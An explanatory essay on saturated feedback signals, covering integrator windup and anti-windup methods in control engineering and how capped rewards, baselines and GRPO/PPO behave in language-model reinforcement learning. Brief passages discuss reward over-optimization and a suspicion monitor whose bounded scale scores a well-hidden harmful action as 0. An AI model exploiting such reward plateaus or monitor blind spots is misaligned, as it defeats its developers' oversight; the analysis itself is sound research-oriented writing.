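# Optimizers and saturated feedback signals

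## Feedback loops, rewards and limits

A feedback loop measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to choose the next action. Thermostats and cruise controls work this way, as does much of the training of modern AI systems, in which a program scores a model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more common. These loops need a signal that changes when the thing it measures changes, but real signals have a limited range. Engineers call a signal saturated when it reaches the end of its range and stays there even if the thing it measures keeps moving in the same direction.

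Control engineers have a well-developed theory of how saturated feedback loops fail and how to fix them. It is much less clear how far that theory applies to AI systems that optimize a score with a maximum, or that are monitored on a bounded scale.

### A heated room

In a room with a radiator and a thermostat, the occupant picks a target temperature, the setpoint r. The sensor, a thermometer, measures the actual temperature y. The difference e = r − y is the error. The controller is the rule that turns the error into a command u, and the actuator, here the valve and the radiator, carries out the command. If the setpoint is 21 degrees and the room is at 18, the error is 3, the controller commands heat, the room warms, and the error shrinks.

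The simplest controller makes the command proportional to the error. It commands no heat when the error is zero, so the room settles slightly cold. In an example from Åström and Murray's control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* (2020), proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave permanent errors of 50, 33 and 17 percent of the requested change. Raising the gain further doesn't solve the problem, because the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8. The usual remedy is an integral term, which adds up the error over time and keeps raising the command for as long as any error remains. If the command and the error both settle at constant values, the error must be zero, because a non-zero error would keep the sum growing and the command would keep changing with it.

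The argument assumes that the loop can settle, but a radiator has a maximum output. O'Reilly's *Implementation Issues*, a chapter from a textbook on feedback control for computer systems, illustrates this with the same heated room. A high enough setting on the dial can require more heat than the heating system can produce. A setting below the current temperature is worse, because the controller can only switch the heat off and wait. The chapter's other example is a pool of servers, where further demands from the controller have no effect once every machine is online.

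### Hard limits and gradual ones

The standard mathematical description of a limit is the saturation function:

sat(u) = max(−L, min(u, L))

The function leaves a command between −L and L unchanged and replaces any command outside that range with the nearer limit. With L = 10, a command of 7 produces 7, while commands of 12 and 1,200 both produce 10. The limits need not be symmetric. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) gives a general form with separate upper and lower limits, which suits the radiator, whose limits are full power and zero.

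According to *Stability and Stabilization of Linear Systems with Saturating Actuators*, practically all control systems have limits of this kind, and a designer who ignores them risks poor performance or even instability. The risk arises because saturation interrupts feedback. Johansson, in lecture notes for a control course at KTH in Stockholm, describes a system with a saturated actuator as running in open loop, which means that measurements still arrive but changes in them no longer alter what the actuator does. Normal control returns only when the command comes back inside the limits.

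Sensors saturate too. A thermometer whose scale stops at 30 degrees reads 30 whether the room is at 30 or 38. This case deserves as much attention as the radiator, because when an AI system trains against a capped score, the measurement saturates.

Some limits take effect gradually. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (Hammad, 2024) surveys the functions that neural networks apply to their internal signals, several of which flatten out in this way. The best known is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at x = 0 and about 0.00005 at x = 10, roughly 5,500 times smaller. Mathematically, the curve never becomes completely flat, so a larger input always gives a larger output and the ranking of inputs is preserved. In practice, the differences between outputs soon become too small to distinguish from noise or rounding error.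 At x = 20, for example, ordinary 32-bit computer arithmetic returns exactly 1. A gradual limit therefore loses information progressively rather than all at once, as a hard limit does. A learning algorithm that follows slopes may make little more progress with a slope of 0.00005 than with a slope of zero.

### Learning from a reward

An engineer writes the rule that an ordinary thermostat follows, but a thermostat could also learn its rule by trial and error. Lambert (2026) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to introduce reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The thermostat's policy is its rule for choosing an action, here whether to turn the heater on or off at a given temperature. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches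 the heater more or less at random, but over many attempts the actions that led to reward become more frequent.

This signal carries less information than the error in the engineered loop. An error of +3 shows both the direction and the size of the correction. A reward only scores the action taken, so the algorithm has to try different actions and compare their scores. The thermostat's reward also has a maximum of 1, with a plateau at the top where 69°F and 71°F give the same reward. There is another plateau at the bottom, where 40°F and 60°F both give zero, although 60°F is much closer to the target.

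With a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is usually a whole answer to a prompt. No simple formula can grade most answers, so developers train a reward model, a second network that approximates human judgement. People pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and training adjusts the reward model until the sigmoid of the difference between two answers' scores matches the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. The raw scores have no built-in maximum, although developers sometimes rescale them to between 0 and 1. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a simpler checker that gives a reward only for a correct result.

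The standard method of learning from such scores is the policy gradient. The model produces an answer and receives a reward. The algorithm computes which change in the model's parameters would make that answer more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction or the opposite one, in proportion to a number measuring how good the answer was. The raw reward can serve as that number, but it makes the updates noisy. If all answers score between 90 and 100, the algorithm makes every answer it samples more likely, good or mediocre, and the useful differences show only after many samples.

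Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score on that prompt. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. If two answers score 3 and 1 and the baseline is their average, 2, the advantages are +1 and −1, and training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. A baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the direction of training on average. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. Learning depends on differences between the answers' rewards, and an answer with zero advantage produces no update.

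Two common algorithms in this field differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word), and uses that prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline. This saves the memory a critic would occupy, and the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group.

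PPO's objective is also designed to saturate. The algorithm compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. If a token has a positive advantage and the permitted margin is 20 percent, the objective goes flat (in Lambert's word, it "saturates") once the token becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, and the token stops contributing to the update. This keeps a single batch of data from moving the policy too far, but a rare and important token, such as a key step in reasoning, can cross the margin early and drop out of the update when the model should be learning it.

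### Drift, over-optimization and monitors

Even with small steps, a policy can end up far from the model it started as. Many training runs discourage this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For each answer the policy produces, the calculation takes the logarithm of the answer's probability under the current policy and subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The penalty is the average of these differences multiplied by a weight. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5 contributes about 2.3, so a weight of 0.1 lowers the reward by about 0.23 points. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still uses the penalty, while many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers have stopped using it.

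The main reason to constrain a policy is over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. A model may learn to write long, confident answers that score well but don't help users, or to repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to rate highly. Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An over-optimized model can keep scoring well on new examples, but the score itself is an imperfect target. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

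Over-optimization in this sense requires a score that still changes with the policy's behavior, because the policy is following a slope that leads to the wrong place. A saturated score has no slope to follow. The two problems can occur one after the other in the same training run, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. For instance, capping the reward removes the incentive to keep raising the score, but it also creates a plateau where the score is saturated.

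Scores can also saturate outside training. A monitor is a person, program or model that scores behaviour for signs of trouble, and its output may go to an alarm or a human reviewer without ever changing the policy. If a monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 100, a mildly suspicious action and a disastrous one may both score 100, and a harmless action and a well-hidden harmful one may both score 0.

### A flat score and a finished job

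When a score stops rising, the system may have achieved its aim, or the scale may have run out. In the heated room, an occupant can usually tell which. If the room has reached its setpoint, the radiator runs at part power, and opening a window makes the thermometer reading fall and the radiator respond. If the radiator has saturated, it runs at full power and the room is still cold. Saturation is harder to detect in the thermometer. If its scale stops at 21 degrees and the setpoint is also 21, the error is zero whether the room is at 21 degrees or 35. Training toward the maximum of a capped reward has a similar problem, since the target is also the end of the scale.

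It helps to track the true value and the measured score separately. Each can either vary across the behaviours in question or stay flat.

| True value | Measured score | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Varies | Varies | A kitchen scale weighs flour, well inside its range |
| Varies | Flat | A whole class gets full marks on an easy exam, though some pupils know far more than others |
| Flat | Varies | Two equally good essays get different marks because one has neater handwriting |
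| Flat | Flat | A child who has mastered the times tables gets 20 out of 20 on every quiz |

The easy exam and the times-table quiz both produce a column of full marks, so the teacher can't tell from the marks alone whether there was more to measure. The teacher has to find out some other way, for example by setting a harder paper. A score that still changes can also mislead. In the essay example, an optimizer will follow differences in handwriting marks as readily as differences in quality. Over-optimization, where the score goes up while the true value goes down, also belongs in the kitchen scale's row, so a signal in that row isn't necessarily safe to train on.

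Which row applies can depend on the range of behaviours being compared. The learning thermostat's reward differs between a room at 60°F and one at 70°F, but is the same at 69°F and 71°F. If the occupant cannot feel a two-degree difference, this plateau is harmless and prevents pointless adjustments. In a laboratory that needs exactly 70°F, however, the reward would not show that the room was a degree off.

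The comparison with control engineering raises three questions about AI systems. The first is whether a system can get worse without anyone noticing when its score is saturated and no longer reflects real differences in behaviour. The second concerns windup, the engineering term for the continued growth of a controller's integral term while its actuator is saturated, and whether anything inside a model or its training algorithm grows in a similar way. The third is whether an optimizer settles on a harmless behaviour when many behaviours share the top reward, or exploits the plateau and ends up with one that the designers would have ruled out if their score could detect it.

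## Integrator windup and anti-windup

Windup is the best understood of the failures that saturation causes. Makers of analogue industrial controllers knew about it and often kept their tricks for avoiding it as trade secrets, according to Åström and Hägglund's *PID Controllers* (1995). Engineers ran into the problem again when they began to write controllers as computer programs, and this time they published their solutions. Åström and Rundqwist's *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (1989), the classic paper, reviews several ad hoc remedies and gives a general procedure that unifies them.

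### What the integral term stores

An integral term removes the steady offset that proportional control leaves. In a water tank that leaks 0.3 units per step, the integral term settles when it alone makes the pump replace those 0.3 units. The stored sum then equals the leak, even though nobody has measured the leak. Wittenmark (1989), in *Integrators, Nonlinearities and Antireset Windup for Different Control Structures*, says that most control schemes include integrators to remove such offsets, and attributes windup to the interaction between the integrator and the actuator's limits.

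The method works because a lasting error normally means that the command is too small. Once the pump is at full power, however, the error lasts because the pump can do no more. The controller keeps raising its command with no effect on the pump, and the stored sum grows to a value unrelated to the leak. When the level passes the target, the error has to stay negative for a long time before the sum comes back down.

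A large setpoint change, a large disturbance or a broken part can start windup. Åström and Hägglund also describe cases in which no actuator is at its limit. Several controllers may share one valve through a selector, and those that the selector has not picked keep integrating errors they cannot correct. Windup needs only a stored sum of errors and a command that no longer has any effect.

### A worked example

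Take the same tank without the leak, and a pump that can add or remove at most 1 unit per step. With y for the level, e for the error, I for the stored term and u for the command, the loop is:

y(k+1) = y(k) + sat(u(k))

u(k) = 0.5e(k) + I(k)

I(k+1) = I(k) + 0.2e(k)

The tank starts empty with I = 0, and the target is 5. At step 0 the error is 5 and the controller commands 2.5, but the pump delivers only 1. At step 1 the error is 4. The proportional term falls to 2 and the stored term rises to 1, so the command increases to 3, and the pump still delivers 1. The level rises 1 unit per step and reaches the target at step 5. By then the stored term is 3.0, so the pump keeps running at full power even though the error is zero. It doesn't slow down until step 8, and the level peaks at 8.9.

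The second run adds one rule that freezes I whenever the command exceeds the limit and the error would push the command further past it. The command still exceeds the limit for the first three steps, but I does not accumulate error during them, and the level peaks at 5.96.

| Step | Level, plain | I, plain | Command, plain | Level, frozen | I, frozen | Command, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
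| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.55 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.90 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.96 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| 9 | 8.90 | 1.80 | −0.15 | 5.81 | 0.14 | −0.27 |
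| 12 | 6.90 | −0.31 | −1.26 | 4.99 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 17 | 3.69 | −0.40 | 0.26 | 4.85 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A tank without a leak needs no pumping once it is at the target, so I has to end at zero, which means the errors added into it must cancel. In the plain run, the errors on the way up add to 15 and bring I to 3.0, so the level has to stay above the target for a long time to cancel them. It then swings down to 3.69 and settles to within 0.2 of the target only at step 26. In the frozen run, the integrator adds only errors of 2, 1 and 0.1 on the way up. The level never falls below 4.72 after the peak, and it settles to within 0.2 of the target at step 17.

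Saturation causes only part of the 8.9. With a pump of unlimited strength, the same controller would still peak at 7.39, because the integrator accumulates error on the way up. A lower integral gain would reduce this part of the overshoot.

Åström and Hägglund simulated a continuous-time loop of the same type. The integral term also peaked when the error crossed zero. Their controller had a higher gain relative to its limits, so the command then switched between the two limits several times before the loop settled.

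### Clamping and conditional integration

The simplest remedy, clamping, puts a bound M on the stored term:

I(k+1) = max(−M, min(I(k) + 0.2e(k), M))

In the tank, M = 1 lowers the peak from 8.9 to 6.55, but someone has to choose M. If M is smaller than the steady effort the tank needs, the offset returns. For example, with M = 0.2 and a leak of 0.3, the level stays 0.2 units low. If M is as large as the actuator's limit, the controller can handle any load the pump can, but the stored term still grows to M during a long climb.

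Under conditional integration, the rule from the second run, the controller adds the error to I only when doing so will not drive a saturated command further past its limit. Some simpler versions skip this check on direction and stop integrating whenever the actuator is saturated or the error is large. Åström and Hägglund warn that these can get stuck with a permanent error.

Suppose, for example, that a heated room has a setpoint of 21 degrees, full power holds it at 24, and the stored term is 3 when integration stops. The error is −3, so the proportional part is −1.5 and the command is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. The heater stays at full power. Because the rule forbids integration under saturation, the stored term cannot drain, and the room stays at 24 degrees indefinitely. Lund University's *Handin 4*, a set of exercises for doctoral students, includes an exercise on constructing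 such a counterexample. With the direction check, the stored term drains because a negative error moves the command back towards its range.

The terminology in this field is confusing. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) uses "integrator clamping" for conditional integration and "control signal clamping" for a fast form of the method described next.

Two older approaches keep windup from starting. One limits how far and how fast the setpoint may change, so that setpoint changes don't saturate the actuator. This tends to make the controller needlessly conservative, and it doesn't prevent windup caused by disturbances. The other comes from early controllers in which a motor drove the valve directly. The valve's position served as the integral, so integration stopped when the valve hit its end stop. Digital controllers can imitate this by computing only the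 change in the command at each step and adding it to the last value the actuator applied.

### Back-calculation

Back-calculation feeds the difference between the applied command and the intended one back into the integrator:

I(k+1) = I(k) + 0.2e(k) + (1/Tt)(sat(u(k)) − u(k))

The last term is zero whenever the actuator is inside its range, so the remedy doesn't affect normal operation. When the controller output is 2.5 and the actuator delivers 1, the difference is −1.5 and the stored term shrinks in proportion to it. The tracking time Tt sets how fast this happens. In the tank, the peak is 7.76 with a tracking time of 10 steps, 6.43 with 2.5 steps, and 5.96 with 1 step.

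Åström and Hägglund work out where the stored term ends up. If the actuator stays at its upper limit and the error holds steady, I stops changing when the two inputs to the integrator cancel. With the gains used here, that happens when:

u = 1 + 0.2 × Tt × e

So the command exceeds the limit by a fixed multiple of the error and no more. With Tt = 2.5, the excess is 0.5e, which equals the proportional part, and the stored term approaches 1, the pump's limit. With Tt = 1, the stored term must be lower. It drops to −0.5 after the first step, so the pump leaves its limit earlier. From step 4 on, this run is identical to the frozen one.

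A short tracking time Tt makes the controller fragile. Calerga's *PID Windup*, a teaching module, includes a case in which one brief measurement error saturates the command of a controller that also reacts to the error's rate of change. Back-calculation then resets the integral term I, and a large disturbance follows although nothing was wrong with the process. KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control Lecture 7* (2010) explains that when Tt is very short, the correction outweighs the ordinary error term, so I reflects the latest episodes of saturation instead of the accumulated history of errors.

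Engineers usually choose Tt based on the integral time Ti, which is the proportional gain divided by the integral gain, or 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 steps in the tank. For a controller with only proportional and integral terms, they commonly set Tt = Ti. If there is also a derivative term, which acts on the error's rate of change and has time constant Td, a common choice is Tt = √(Ti × Td).

Back-calculation also requires the actuator's actual output. If that output can't be measured, the controller has to include a model of the actuator, and a model with the wrong limit brings back some windup or restricts the command unnecessarily. A saturated sensor is harder to deal with because the controller has no second value to compare with the reading.

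Caparroz and colleagues simulated these methods on processes that respond with a lag and a delay, and summed the absolute error in each run. No method was best in every case. Back-calculation with Tt = Ti did best when a setpoint change briefly saturated the actuator, the controller was aggressive, and the delay was a sixth of the lag. In that case, immediately resetting the stored term produced up to 65 percent more error. When the delay equalled the lag, all the alternatives they could apply beat Tt = Ti, but by at most 7 percent.

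The choice of method mattered most when the target was out of reach for a while and then changed. With a heavily saturated actuator, the wrong method could be up to 15 times worse than the best.

For temporary disturbances, the customary Tt = Ti usually performed poorly. The best tracking time was always shorter than Ti, and under mild saturation an immediate reset was best. In one example, tuning the tracking time cut the total error by 38 percent. Caparroz and colleagues also propose a hybrid that cancels the part of the latest integral step that would deepen the saturation, then drains the remainder by back-calculation. These results come from simulations of one family of processes with one controller tuning method, so the percentages may not carry over to other loops, though the best anti-windup choice will probably still depend on the situation.

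### Observers and other controllers with memory

A controller can have memory other than a single sum. Many controllers contain an observer, a running simulation of the process that estimates quantities no sensor measures, such as the temperature inside a wall. In standard notation, with x̂ for the estimate and v for the command, the observer-based scheme in KTH's lecture is:

dx̂/dt = A x̂ + B sat(v) + K(y − C x̂)

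v = L(x_m − x̂)

A describes how the process changes by itself, B is the effect of the command, and C relates the state to the measurement. K sets how strongly prediction errors correct the estimate. The second line computes the command from the gap between the desired state x_m and the estimate. The anti-windup measure is to use the limited command sat(v) in the first line instead of v. If the observer simulates a heater delivering 5 kilowatts while the real one delivers 1, the estimate drifts from the true state, and the controller keeps acting on the wrong estimate after the heater leaves its limit.

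The same idea extends to any linear controller with an internal state x_c:

dx_c/dt = F x_c + G y + K(sat(u) − u), where u = C x_c + D y

Without the K term, F alone determines whether the state decays or accumulates, and for an integrator F is zero, so the state does not decay. Inside the limits, the K term is zero and the controller behaves as designed. At a limit, sat(u) is constant and F − KC governs the state, so the designer can usually choose K to make the state decay. For a single integrator, K is 1/Tt and the formula reduces to back-calculation. *A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* shows that all the linear, time-invariant anti-windup schemes known when it was published are special cases of one general structure.

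The observer is harder to design because it needs a reasonably accurate model of the process, and the designer has to choose a set of gains instead of one tracking time. Caparroz and colleagues describe a variant that derives the correction from the controller itself and needs no tuning, but it requires the inverse of the controller's dynamics, which can be numerically awkward.

*Windup prevention when using Davison's approach to disturbance rejection* distinguishes controller windup, caused by slow or unstable dynamics in the controller, from plant windup, in which the process itself responds badly to saturation. Its proposed scheme prevents controller windup with simple structural changes, but needs additional dynamic elements in the controller to prevent plant windup.

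### What no remedy can do

Anti-windup doesn't raise the actuator's limit. A pump that moves 1 unit per step needs at least five steps to raise the level by 5 units, whatever the controller does. In the table, both runs are at 4 after four steps, and the run with anti-windup is slightly behind at step 5. The University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup*, a lecture on control systems, shows the same limitation in an electric motor tested at several voltage limits. Anti-windup removed the large overshoots and oscillations, but the motor still took longer to reach its target speed when the voltage limit was lower.

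If the leak were 1.5 units per step, no controller could hold the level. Anti-windup would only ensure that the controller recovered promptly after somebody repaired the leak.

Saturation is more dangerous when the process is unstable. For example, a process might multiply its own deviation by 1.5 at each step, y(k+1) = 1.5y(k) + sat(u(k)), with the same limit of 1. From a deviation of 2, full correction gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the deviation stays at 2. From 2.1, it gives 2.15, then about 2.23, and the deviation grows forever however well the controller manages its internal state. The only solutions are a stronger actuator or a way to keep the deviation from exceeding 2.

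### Anti-windup as a method of constrained optimization

Besides limiting the harm caused by windup, anti-windup can make an integral controller solve a constrained optimization problem, as Hauswirth, Dörfler and Teel (2020) show in *Anti-Windup Approximations of Oblique Projected Dynamics for Feedback-Based Optimization*.

The problem is to choose an input u that minimizes a cost Φ(u) while staying inside an allowed set. In a power grid, u might be the outputs of many generators and the set their limits. Ordinary gradient descent moves u in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. Projected gradient descent does the same inside the set, but at the boundary it discards any part of the movement that would leave the set, so u slides along the edge or stops there. Mathematicians call systems that move this way projected dynamical systems.

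In its simplest form, the controller with anti-windup is:

du/dt = −∇Φ(P(u)) − (1/K)(u − P(u))

P(u) is the allowed point nearest to u. For a single input with upper and lower limits, P is the saturation function. The first term is integral action, which accumulates the gradient. The controller evaluates this gradient at the input the actuator actually applies. The second term is back-calculation, with K as the tracking time.

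As a one-dimensional example, suppose the cost is Φ(u) = ½(u − 3)² and the actuator can apply an input of at most 1, which is then the best allowed input. When the internal value u passes 1, the applied input stays at 1, where the gradient is −2. The gradient term alone would then cause windup, raising u at a rate of 2 forever. With the anti-windup term, u stops rising when (u − 1)/K = 2, at u = 1 + 2K. The internal value settles at 2 for K = 0.5 and at 1.02 for K = 0.01, and the applied input is exactly 1 in both cases.

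Hauswirth and colleagues prove three results about this kind of system:

- As K goes to zero, the path of the controller converges to the path of the projected system over any finite period. The allowed set need not be convex, but every point close enough to it must have a single nearest point in the set, and the functions involved must be reasonably smooth.
- If the projected system settles at some set of states, the controller ends up as close to that set as one likes, provided K is small enough.
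- If the allowed set is convex, the curvature of the cost is at least β and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, then for any K below 4β/L² the applied input converges exactly to the optimum.

The third result is the most useful for a given controller because it doesn't require K to shrink towards zero. In the one-dimensional case, β and L are both 1, so the theorem covers any K below 4. A companion paper, *On the Differentiability of Projected Trajectories and the Robust Convergence* (Hauswirth, Dörfler and Teel, 2020), shows that any positive K works if the set is convex. The cost need not be convex, though the guarantee then covers only points where no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement.

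This controller resembles a penalty method, which adds a penalty for leaving the set to the objective and follows the gradient of the sum. The formulas differ only in that the penalty method evaluates the objective's gradient at u instead of at P(u). In the one-dimensional case with K = 0.5, the penalty method settles at about 1.67, outside the limit of 1, where the gradients of the objective and the penalty cancel. Clipping that value to 1 gives the optimum here, but clipping generally doesn't when several inputs interact. With anti-windup, the internal value is also outside the set, but its nearest allowed point is optimal.

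Anti-windup is attractive in practice because the equipment carries out the projection. The controller needs only a measurement of what the actuators applied and a model of how the inputs affect the outputs once the system has settled, not a description of the limits or an estimate of steady disturbances. In a simulation by Hauswirth and colleagues with 100 inputs and 300 constraints, the applied inputs converged to the optimum.

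These guarantees don't cover every loop with anti-windup. The analysis leaves out proportional control, and the application to optimization assumes a process that is stable and settles quickly compared with the controller. The tank in the worked example meets none of these conditions. Also, only the applied input reaches the optimum. The controller's stored value settles somewhere else, so reading it as the answer would give the wrong number.

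### When the optimum moves

These results are for a fixed optimum. *Anti-windup design for internal model online constrained optimization* (Casti and Zampieri, 2025) addresses an optimum that moves, as it does when electricity demand changes through the day. The limit in this case is a step in the algorithm rather than a physical limit. The step replaces every negative number with zero because the problem permits only non-negative answers.

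Projected gradient descent can follow a moving optimum, but it tends to lag behind because it has no information about where the optimum is going. Casti and Zampieri build that information into the algorithm. An integrator can cancel a constant disturbance because its output stays constant when its input is zero. Similarly, an algorithm that can generate a ramp or a sine wave internally can follow the same kind of signal without a lasting error. Control engineers call this the internal model principle.

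The additional memory makes windup possible. Suppose the best unconstrained answer swings between +1 and −1. For half of each cycle, the constraint holds the answer at zero, and the gradient stays nonzero whatever the algorithm does. The internal model keeps accumulating this gradient as if it were a tracking error, so the algorithm starts from a distorted state when the best answer becomes positive again.

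Casti and Zampieri therefore design the algorithm in two stages. They first ignore the constraint and choose the internal model and its gains so that the gradient goes to zero for any curvature of the objective between a known minimum and maximum. They then add a correction that feeds the effect of the projection back into the internal model, as back-calculation does for a saturated valve. The second stage uses established stability theory for anti-windup, which applies because replacing negative numbers with zero has the properties the theory requires of a saturation.

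The design applies to quadratic costs with fixed curvature. It requires knowing the model of how the cost changes, but not the model's starting state. Casti and Zampieri compare it with classical methods in numerical simulations, which do not settle how it performs when that model is wrong. The construction shows that windup can occur in software without an actuator, if an algorithm keeps accumulating gradients while a projection blocks their effect.

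## Where a limit can sit in a training loop

Training by reward has the parts of a control loop. The controller is the optimizer, the algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the policy. The policy is the thing controlled, like the room or the tank, and the reward model or monitor is the sensor. The policy's weights, its adjustable numbers, keep a running total: with plain gradient steps, each weight equals its starting value plus the sum of all its updates, much as the integral term is the sum of past errors.

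Control engineers have worked out much of this correspondence for optimization in general. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, treat a controller that follows the gradient of a cost as an integral controller, which can rest only where the gradient is zero. They leave reinforcement learning out of their survey. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, a position paper, applies control theory to language models with a toy model:

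w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the weights, u is the optimizer's update, and y is a score, such as toxicity, that should stay near a target. The first line is an integrator. The second assumes that the score responds to the weights the same way everywhere, through a known vector c. That assumption fails above a ceiling, where the score stops responding, as if c were zero.

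### Three places for a limit

| Location of the limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement | A reward that stops at 1 | The score stays at 1 while the policy can still change |
| The policy's outputs | A probability that cannot exceed 1, or a robot motor with a maximum torque | The output stops changing while the weights can still grow |
| A variable that enforces a constraint | A Lagrange multiplier that the software caps at 10 | The pressure on the policy stops rising while the violation continues |

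When the measurement saturates, the optimizer can still change the policy but can't measure the effect. When an output saturates, as with the pump at full power, the optimizer may still receive an error signal but can no longer correct the error. Output saturation is gradual in language models because they compute probabilities from unbounded internal scores called logits, which can keep growing after the probabilities have almost stopped changing.

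A Lagrange multiplier is an integrator, since it adds up the constraint violation over time. If the policy can't satisfy the constraint, the multiplier keeps rising until something caps it.

### Does a saturated reward cause windup?

A capped reward can saturate without causing windup. Windup also requires an accumulator in the training loop, an error that keeps flowing into it during saturation, and a limit that stops the accumulated value from correcting that error.

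Training accumulates updates in the weights, but this accumulator is often leaky. Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

The error is where the argument fails. For a sampled answer a, the policy gradient update is:

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a)

θ stands for the weights, α for the learning rate, R for the reward, b for the baseline and π(a) for the probability of the answer. The tank's integrator adds the target minus the measurement, which stays large for as long as the pump can't keep up. The optimizer adds the advantage, whose baseline normally tracks the policy's own scores. If every answer earns a ceiling of 1 and the baseline is also 1, the update is α × 0 × ∇log π(a), which is zero. The accumulator receives nothing, so it can't wind up.

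The zero update is well known. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives it for GRPO, where equal rewards in a group give zero advantages and a zero gradient, so learning stalls. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a blog post, describes the same effect at the low end of the scale, in a run that never assigned any reward and so had a policy gradient of zero. The conclusion that a saturated reward therefore doesn't cause windup is derived from the update rule and the definition of windup, and is not a published finding.

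The limit is also in a different place in training than in the tank, where the stored term acts through a pump that saturates. The weights are part of the policy, so changes to them can still change behaviour when the reward is capped.

The optimizer's input is zero only if the whole reward is constant. Developers often add small rewards for brevity or formatting, and *EFRame* (2025) warns that these dominate when all answers in a group are correct or all are wrong. GRPO makes this worse by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two correct answers score 1.00 and 0.99 because one is slightly longer. Their mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. The accuracy reward has saturated, but the optimizer still favors the shorter answer as strongly as it would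 favor a correct answer over a wrong one.

### Drift without a baseline

If the baseline is missing or too low, a saturated reward still moves the policy. Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B, both of which earn a reward of 1, and picks A with probability p = σ(θ). With a baseline of zero and a learning rate of 0.1, drawing A changes θ by 0.1(1 − p), and drawing B changes it by −0.1p.

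| Probability of A | Change in θ after drawing A | Change in θ after drawing B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 | +0.001 | −0.099 | 0 |

A comes up with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so their contributions to the average step, 0.1p(1 − p) and −0.1p(1 − p), always cancel. But each update takes one of the two actual steps, and these add up to a random walk. Starting from even odds, the typical displacement of θ after 400 updates is just under 1, enough to raise one answer's probability from 50 percent to about 72 percent even though neither answer is better. With a baseline of 1, every entry in the table would be zero.

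Larger samples slow the drift. If k of K sampled answers are A, the averaged update is 0.1(k/K − p), so the policy moves in proportion to the difference between the observed share of A and its probability p. That difference typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the effect of a low baseline "committal" behaviour, since the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. They tested it on a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so even the worse action was reinforced when sampled. They used the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps when it samples unlikely actions. Of 100 runs at each of three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 percent settled on the worse action. They also prove that such a run can choose the worse action forever.

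The same argument applies when two equally good answers each earn a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. Under the natural gradient, each draw of B moves θ at least α further from A, so the probability of A shrinks fast enough that the policy has a positive probability of drawing B forever. The ordinary gradient in the table doesn't trap the policy permanently, though a policy that has drifted to 99 percent on one answer may stay close to that level for a very long time.

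*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's expected reward as a baseline helps the natural policy gradient by making its updates less aggressive. The common explanation, that baselines reduce noise, can't account for this benefit because the variance is unbounded with or without one. When every answer receives the maximum reward, the expected reward equals that maximum and the updates vanish.

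A baseline doesn't stop the drift if the plateau covers only some of the answers. As long as a group contains wrong answers, the correct ones have positive advantages, and the correct answer that happens to appear most often gets the most reinforcement. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour. Which correct answer comes to dominate can therefore depend on chance early in training.

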